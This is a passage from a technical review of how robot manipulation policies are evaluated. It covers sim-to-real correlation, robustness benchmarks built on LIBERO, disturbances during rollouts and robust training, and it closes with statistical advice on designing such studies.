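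The background photograph works only if the camera stays still, but most current arm policies also use a camera on the moving wrist. *POLARIS*, a 2026 paper by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, replaces the photograph with a three-dimensional reconstruction, which the simulator can show from any angle. To build an environment, someone films the scene for two to five minutes with a printed calibration board in view to set the scale. Software then represents the scene as many small coloured discs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the video, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It also extracts a solid surface from the discs so that simulated objects can rest on it and collide with it. A separate scan of the robot goes through the same process, and each disc on the arm moves with the part it belongs to. A generative model turns photographs of the objects into 3D models. The user then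 places everything in the scene and defines what counts as success. Building an environment takes under 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

These environments did not rank policies reliably at first, mainly because of subtle visual differences such as missing shadows between objects. Jain and colleagues therefore trained each policy for another 1,000 steps, using a mix of data that was 10% simulated demonstrations. The demonstrations, about 350 in all, came from 15 other simulated scenes and did not include the test tasks. As a result, the policy tested in the simulator differs slightly from the one run on the robot.

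The study compared five policies in six environments, with 20 real rollouts for each combination, and measured progress from 0 to 1. Simulated and real scores had an average correlation of 0.83. With only five policies, a correlation of 0.83 in a single environment has an approximate 95% confidence interval of about -0.2 to 0.99. The result is more convincing than that interval suggests because the correlation was at least 0.81 in each of the six environments, although the same five policies appear in all of them. The correlation with RoboArena's progress scores was 0.98, but it was calculated from only four policies and has an approximate interval of 0.3 to almost 1.

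Older simulated benchmarks were much worse at predicting the real performance of the same policies. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO after training on its tasks, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

NVIDIA's *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on 120 tabletop tasks in realistic-looking simulated scenes that are not copies of real places. The policies had learned only from real DROID recordings and received no extra training. Each policy made ten attempts per task, or 1,200 in total, which gives π0.5's overall success rate of 28.0% a standard error of about 1.3 points. Results for single tasks are much less certain. *RoboLab* puts the uncertainty at about 30 points either way for ten attempts near a 50% success rate, and recommends at least 100 attempts for conclusions about one task. Even 100 attempts are too few to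 reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from 60%, which takes almost 400 attempts per policy.

| Simulator | What it was compared with | Policies | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | Same tasks on a real robot | 6 | 0.92 |
| PolaRiS | Same scenes on real robots | 5 | 0.83 |
| PolaRiS | RoboArena progress scores | 4 | 0.98 |
| RoboLab | RoboArena Elo ratings | 4 | 0.68 |

RoboLab ranked its four policies in the same order as RoboArena (ρ = 1.00), which would happen by chance once in 24 times. Its lower Pearson correlation does not show that it is worse than PolaRiS, because Elo ratings come from wins and losses and need not rise linearly with success rates, whereas PolaRiS compared two sets of progress scores. NVIDIA's leaderboard now lists 21 policies with success rates from 3.4% to 86.0%, so a comparison with real robots could include far more than four.

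### Agreement on ranking and on success rates

A simulator can rank policies correctly but get all their success rates wrong. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 60% of the time on a real robot and 45%, 40% and 30% of the time in simulation, both the Pearson and the rank correlation are exactly 1. A high correlation is therefore not enough to decide whether a robot is safe to use, because that depends on the real failure rate.

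The available evidence suggests that simulators do not yet predict absolute success rates well. For three policies that opened and closed drawers in SIMPLER, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 27 points before visual corrections and 14 points after all of them. When Jain and colleagues varied the friction, mass and motor settings in PolaRiS, every policy did worse, but the ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of at least 0.76. The simulated success rate thus depends on physical details that nobody has measured exactly. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the match in absolute performance could be much better.

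Rankings are also less secure than the correlations suggest, because the tests included policies of very different quality. A developer usually has to choose between similar versions of one policy. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation can be unstable when real success rates are close together. To deal with this, Li and colleagues introduced a measure called mean maximum rank violation:

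$$\mathrm{MMRV} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j\big]$$

Here R is the real success rate, N is the number of policies, and the bracket is 1 if the simulator ranks the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two policies at 80% and 81% adds almost nothing to the score, while swapping two at 80% and 40% adds a lot. SIMPLER averaged 0.06, compared with 0.38 for action error.

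Defenders of simulated testing reply that it doesn't need to reproduce absolute success rates. Li and colleagues designed SIMPLER to show whether a change makes a policy better or worse, and they expect final results to come from real robots. A developer with 40 candidates can use the simulator to discard most of them and spend the real rollouts on the last two or three. This is reasonable, but developers must still measure rare failures on the real robot, which is slow. Even 300 real rollouts without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Snyder and colleagues point to statistically valid methods that combine a few real trials with many simulated ones, although these methods do not yet compare policies.

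*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposed reporting the gap between simulated and real success rates separately from errors in ranking. RoboLab, which shares several authors with that paper, reports only how well its scores and ranking agree with RoboArena's, so its 28.0% success rate for π0.5 should not be read as a forecast of how often the policy would succeed in a real kitchen.

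### Results from different laboratories

Success rates from two laboratories are hard to compare even when both use real robots, because camera angles, lighting, object positions and the person who decides when to stop a failed attempt all differ. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which ran policies on a group of low-cost arms, reports such problems within a single project. A carton and some velcro wore down during the tests, and one front camera was misaligned for all but one policy. Each task ran on only one robot station, so the benchmark does not show whether another station would have given the same result. Atreya and colleagues consider standard conditions extremely hard to reproduce across institutions, but they did not measure how much results for the same policy differ between laboratories.

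Careful procedure can make repeated tests agree. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports testing each of three policies on 18 real tasks in three rounds under the same protocol, and the overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. This shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that independent laboratories would get the same results.

Some projects avoid the problem by testing policies on shared robots, as TOTO does, or by standardising the equipment. *RoboColosseum* (2026) tests policies on several kinds of robot at several sites under shared rules, and describes a low-cost setup called VLA-REPLICA that other laboratories can rebuild. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers record starting positions, retries and human help, and decide on confidence intervals and stopping rules beforehand.

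A simulator avoids much of the problem of matching test conditions, since every laboratory can run the same files. RoboArena's paired design needs conditions to match only for the few minutes between two rollouts, so a dim room handicaps both policies. However, its ratings only compare policies with one another and don't measure how often the best one will fail at a task.

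## Robustness tests run on robot policies

A robustness test compares a policy's success rate under normal conditions with its success rate after something has changed. Measuring each rate takes many rollouts, so researchers run most of these tests in simulators. Image classification has an older and simpler version of the test.

### Corrupted photographs and changed scenes

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. Researchers train a network on ordinary images, run it on the corrupted ones and divide its error by AlexNet's:

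$$\mathrm{CE}_c \;=\; \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$ that the network misclassifies. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the final score, which is the average over all 15 corruptions. Every network is tested on the same corrupted images, but a robot's reaction to a blurred image changes what its camera records next.

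Robots also face some changes that ImageNet-C cannot reproduce, such as a higher table or an obstacle in the arm's path, because the benchmark only applies filters to existing photographs.

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested the effects of visual changes one at a time. Their robot picked up objects such as a drinks can from a cabinet top, using a policy trained on 115,000 demonstrations of various skills. It succeeded 91.7% of the time under the training conditions, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% under new lighting and 80.6% with new distracting objects. New table textures lowered success to 52.8% and new camera angles to 45.8%. With 24 to 36 trials per kind of change, the order of the first three changes is uncertain, but the gap between them and the last two is clear.

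The researchers covered the cabinet top and the wall behind it with the same patterned paper, so the pattern alone can't explain why performance fell 39 points with one change and 3 with the other. The training data may explain part of the difference, since they contained many backgrounds but only three tables, and the camera angle never varied. In the team's simulated tasks, which used different training data, new backgrounds lowered performance more than new lighting or distracting objects did. Increasing the number of simulated training environments from 5 to 100 cut the largest loss from 40 points to less than 10.

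### Success before and after a change

Most robustness tests of vision-language-action models use LIBERO, usually 40 of its simulated tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with slightly different starting positions. A policy can therefore score above 90% without handling any larger changes.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to these tasks and tested ten models. Success rates for four of the models show the pattern.

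| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Position of the outside camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
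| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

As on the real robot, a new camera position hurt performance far more than a new background. The wrist camera made OpenVLA-OFT much less sensitive to the camera change, probably because the test moved only the outside camera. A knock that shifted both cameras might well hurt performance more.

The two studies had different results for combined changes. If two changes acted independently, and one alone left 80% of the original success rate and the other left 50%, together they would leave 40%. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did worse than this rule predicts when they combined changes in pairs. In simulation, Xie and colleagues found that most pairs were about as hard as the harder change alone, which would leave 50% in the example. This may be because their policies had trained in varied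 environments, whereas OpenVLA-OFT had trained on LIBERO's fixed scenes. A policy that withstands each change separately may still fail when two are combined.

In the LIBERO-PRO tests, moving the objects was among the most damaging changes. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero soon after the displacement passed 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

### Faults during the rollout

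Three benchmarks from 2026 add faults that occur while the robot is acting. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) corrupts, delays or removes camera images. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the images, the instruction, the scene, the robot's commands and its readings of its own position, in 93,800 rollouts at three levels of severity. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) separates changes made before a rollout from changes made during it.

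| Benchmark | Policies | Success without changes | Average success with changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 10 | 76.5% to 97.6% | 15.6% to 69.6% |
| LIBERO-VPro | 6 | 92.5% to 98.8% | 56.4% to 67.3% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 7 | 79.0% to 97.0% | 39.7% to 62.7% |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes before the rollout | 17 | 63.8% to 98.5% | 33.9% to 71.2% |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes during the rollout | 17 | 63.8% to 98.5% | 35.3% to 81.8% |

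The averages depend on each benchmark's mixture of mild and severe changes, so they don't show which benchmark has the more robust policies.

Success without disturbances is a fair guide to which model will do better on average with them, partly because the weakest models are weak everywhere, but it is a poor guide to how much success a model will lose or which disturbances will cause the loss. Across the seven models in LIBERO-MOR, the rankings with and without disturbances have a correlation (ρ) of about 0.88. For the 17 policies in LIBERO-Pro2.0, the correlation is about 0.93 for changes during the rollout and 0.77 for changes before it. The 2026 papers stress that the ranking of models changes under disturbance. In LIBERO-MOR, for example, AVA-VLA beat CogACT by 95.0% to 94.0% without disturbances and lost by 49.7% to 58.3% with them.

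Motion blur can affect policies very differently. With the strongest blur, π0.5 kept only 0.5% of its undisturbed success, whereas TBD-VLA kept about 68%. TBD-VLA also kept about 68% with the mildest blur, so some of its loss may not come from the blur. Chen and colleagues stopped every rollout after 220 steps, though other researchers allow up to 520 for LIBERO's longest tasks. A disturbance that slightly slows the arm could therefore push a long task past the limit.

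### Whether models use the instruction and the image

In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instruction reduced success less than most other changes. Fei and colleagues suspected that the instruction had little effect on the models, so they tested them with a blank one. OpenVLA-OFT's success stayed about the same on one group of ten tasks and fell markedly only on the long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero, and the arm often went for the original object. Zhou and colleagues saw nearly the same movements after replacing the instruction with random letters. When they removed the target object, the arm grasped at the place where it had been.

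But the instruction still affects what these models do. In LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its success rate under three kinds of change to the instruction, including typing errors and missing details. It kept only 0.4% of that rate when one or more irrelevant clauses were added to an otherwise unchanged instruction. So a model that can do some tasks without an instruction can fail at nearly all of them when irrelevant clauses make the instruction longer.

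The evidence on images is similar. In tests by Fei and colleagues, success fell to nearly zero when every camera image was black, but three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts when only the outside view was black. The models in LIBERO-VPro succeeded 81% to 93% of the time with the target object hidden for some or all of the task. Hiding the gripper or the point of contact lowered success much more, to 16% for OpenVLA-OFT. The models may succeed with a hidden target because they have learned where the object usually stands, so their success is not clear evidence of robustness to occlusion. The driving planner that planned almost as well with blank images had the same problem.

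Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised their training tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which shares authors with *LIBERO-PRO*, notes more cautiously that such failures do not by themselves establish memorisation. A policy might recognise a moved object and still miss it because no demonstration contained the arm movements for reaching the new place.

### Brief errors and steady errors

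Classification accuracy has no way to express how long an error lasts or whether the system recovers from it. Suppose a robot's hand is a distance $e_t$ from where it should be at step t, the policy corrects a fraction k of that distance at each step, and a disturbance adds $d_t$:

$$e_{t+1} \;=\; (1-k)\,e_t + d_t$$

If a policy corrects a fraction k = 0.1 of its position error at each step, 12% of the error from a single push remains after 20 steps. Random pushes mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of $1/\sqrt{k(2-k)}$, or 2.3, times the size of one push. A constant push b produces a steady error of b/k, ten times the push. A constant push of 2 millimetres per step would therefore leave the hand 20 millimetres off, enough to miss a handle, while random pushes of that size would leave it about 5 millimetres off.

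In experiments with vision-language-action models, consistent errors have mostly done more harm than brief or random ones. In LIBERO-VPro, temporary blackouts or bursts of noise reduced the success rates of six models by 12.5 to 29.1 percentage points. Outdated images from one of the two cameras lowered them by 62.5 to 81.9 points, because the policy kept correcting errors that the arm no longer had. Guo and colleagues added errors to π0's commands. It succeeded 63.5% of the time with random errors drawn from a uniform distribution, but only 23.0% with a constant offset. This comparison is rough because the two disturbances may have differed in average size. A worn joint can also cause an error that persists for the whole task. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) reports that added friction substantially reduced success even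 when the robot could still physically do the task.

Delayed commands did more harm than lost ones for every model in LIBERO-MOR. On average, the models kept 48% of their success with delays of one to five steps and 70% when 5% to 20% of commands were lost. After a lost command, the next image shows the arm's actual position, whereas a delayed command makes the arm carry out a correction calculated for an earlier position. The comparison depends on the chosen severities, because delays and lost commands have no common scale.

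Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, tested directly how well feedback repairs an error. They placed a small patch, designed to mislead the policy, in the simulated camera images of OpenVLA-OFT, then removed it after a set time and let the policy continue with normal images. For comparison, they ran the task without a patch and disturbed the commands by as much as the patch had, either in a new random direction each time or always in the same direction.

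| Disturbance lasting about two seconds | Rollouts that still succeeded (long tasks) |
|---|---|
| Patch designed to mislead the policy | 36.2% |
| Command errors of equal size, always in one direction | 87.0% |
| Command errors of equal size, in random directions | 89.9% |
| Patch with random content | 95.7% |

The policy recovered from most ordinary errors once they stopped, including those that always pushed in the same direction. It recovered much less often from errors that an attacker had chosen. Wu and colleagues do not know why. The attack had not destroyed anything, since no object left the workspace and every failed rollout ran out of time. These results come from 69 matched rollouts in a simulator, with one kind of patch.

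### Training against disturbances

In experiments in 2021 and 2022, Lechner and colleagues found that adversarial training made a mobile robot and a simulated car perform much worse. Several groups have since trained vision-language-action models to withstand disturbances and measured their success in rollouts.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned π0 with three terms. If L(o, a) is π0's usual training loss for observation o and demonstrated action a, their objective is roughly

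$$\min_\theta\; L(o,a)\;+\;\max_{\delta} L(o,\,a+\delta)\;+\;\max_{\omega,\,\eta} L(\omega(o)+\eta,\;a)$$

The first term preserves ordinary performance. In the second term, δ is the most harmful small error in the action. In the third, ω is a realistic disturbance of the input, such as a rotated image or a reworded instruction, and η is worst-case image noise of up to 8 steps out of 255. There are too many disturbances to try every one at each step, so an algorithm usually picks the one that has recently raised the loss most and occasionally tries the others.

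This training raised success under disturbance by an average of 14 percentage points, but the gain varied by type of disturbance. Success with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 93.8%, while success with a constant offset in the commands rose only from 23.0% to 42.3%. Success under outside forces on the arm, which the training had not included, rose from 37.1% to 40.8%. Training with randomly chosen input disturbances did not help on average (61.8%, against 62.6% for the original π0).

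On a real robot arm, with 25 demonstrations of one task, π0 succeeded 37.5% of the time under disturbance and the robustly trained version succeeded 92.5% of the time. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 65.0% and 95.0%. Both versions succeeded every time without disturbance, so the task was too easy to show whether robust training slightly reduces undisturbed performance.

Other groups used different training data, and two of these efforts show a weakness that their own benchmarks would have missed.

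| Training | Success under disturbance, before and after | Undisturbed success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case errors and noise (Guo and colleagues) | 62.6% → 76.6% | 96.0% → 95.5% |
| 20,000 demonstrations in changed scenes (Fei and colleagues) | 67.9% → 79.5% | 92.5% → 92.1%, in a later test |
| Attacked images (Wu and colleagues, long tasks) | 7.7% → 48.7% | 93.3% → 90.0% |
| Random changes of all colours (colour task on a real arm) | 21.3% → 37.5% | 78.8% → 48.8% |
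| Random changes that preserve hue (same task) | 21.3% → 88.8% | 78.8% → 95.0% |

Fei and colleagues trained a model on changed scenes, and it gained 37 points on camera changes in their own benchmark. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* later tested the model on eight of the 40 LIBERO tasks with a different set of changes, and the extra training made almost no difference. The model scored 59.2% with the extra training and 59.3% without it when the changes came before the rollout, and 63.8% and 64.3% when they came during it. Its robustness was largely specific to the changes in its training data. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reached 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus and 98.2% on undisturbed tasks, but large shifts of viewpoint remained a problem.

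The last two rows of the table come from *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026). Coloured spotlights on the workspace reduced a SmolVLA policy's success on simulated tasks to zero. After training with random changes to hue, brightness and other image properties, the policy's success under attack was 78.8% in one group of tasks, and its undisturbed success fell only from 81.2% to 79.4%. But the trained policy did equally well on grey images, which suggests that it had learned to ignore colour.

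Watanabe and colleagues then tested a real arm on picking up either a red or a blue ball. The policy trained on random colours succeeded 48.8% of the time in normal light, about the same as picking a ball at random. Grasping the wrong ball accounted for 90% of its failures. A version that varied brightness and saturation but not hue did better than the original in both kinds of light. With π0.5, the same method gained only about 4 percentage points in normal light, probably because that model already confused the colours.

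The 2021 conclusion that adversarial training is not ready for robots no longer holds in general. The newer methods start from large pretrained models, and some combine the ordinary training objective with the worst-case one. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, success rates rose slightly under new lighting or with irrelevant objects present, whereas the adversarially trained cars of 2022 crashed much more often in an unfamiliar season. But robust training can still remove an ability that the benchmark doesn't test, as it did with colour, and its benefit may not extend to changes outside the training data. None of these studies measured closed-loop success under a worst-case change to every pixel, the threat that the 2021 gesture network was trained to resist.

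Any loss of undisturbed success is also measured imprecisely. Wu and colleagues tested each trained model in 30 undisturbed rollouts, so each failure lowers the success rate by 3.3 percentage points. Their results rule out a collapse in undisturbed success but not a loss of five points.

### Designing a robustness study

A team that wants to know whether a training method makes robots more robust should train and test on robot recordings. ImageNet is useful for pretraining and for a first screening of ideas. The team should report the number of scenes, objects and operators as well as demonstrations, because the frame count overstates variety. Some kinds of change and some tasks should stay out of training entirely, or the test will measure only familiarity with the disturbances used in training. The tasks should also depend on whatever the training disturbs, so if training varies colour,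 at least one task should require telling colours apart.

Researchers should report camera resolution, network input size and the number of views, because larger inputs are generally easier to attack within the same perturbation budget. They should also state whether the disturbance is applied to the physical scene, the camera image or the downscaled network input. A patch added to the network's input is a stronger attack than one printed on paper and seen from changing angles.

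Each disturbance needs testing at several levels of severity, as in ImageNet-C, and for several durations, because a fault that is brief, lasts the whole rollout or ends halfway tests a different ability. Comparing a deliberate disturbance with a random one of equal size, as Wu and colleagues did, shows whether the deliberate one does extra harm. Runs with a blank image and a blank instruction show whether the policy uses the input under test.

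Chen and colleagues recommend reporting success with and without disturbance from the same set-up, then the ratio of the two, then the results for each disturbance and severity. The ratio alone can mislead. In their data, UniVLA lost fewer percentage points than AVA-VLA (39.3 against 45.3) but kept a smaller share of its success (50.2% against 52.3%), because its success rate without disturbance was lower. An overall average also implicitly weights the types of disturbance. Ten of the 22 disturbances in LIBERO-MOR affect the images, so vision makes up 45% of the score, which may not suit a robot whose main problem is a slow network connection.

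The number of rollouts needed depends on the smallest drop in success rate that matters. Detecting a drop from 85% to 70% takes about 120 rollouts per condition, while detecting a drop from 85% to 80% takes about 900. Small drops are therefore better measured in a simulator, with a few hundred real rollouts to confirm the large effects. The undisturbed condition should have the most rollouts, because every disturbed result is compared with it. Chen and colleagues used the same 200 undisturbed rollouts as the reference for all 66 of a model's settings, so an unlucky set would shift every ratio in the same direction. Each method also needs several training runs, because identical training can produce policies that freeze at very different rates.

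Finally, experimenters should sort failures by what the robot did, because two policies with the same success rate can need quite different repairs, and a collision is worse than an arm that stays at rest. For an arm, useful categories are never starting, going for the wrong object, missing or dropping the right one, running out of time, and hitting something. For a car, leaving the road and hitting another road user should count separately. Recording when the disturbance began and when the first error followed would also show how much time a safety system has to step in. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, a policy trained on attacked images completed 48.7% of the long tasks if it took control 0.4 seconds after the attack took effect, and 21.8% if it took control after two seconds.
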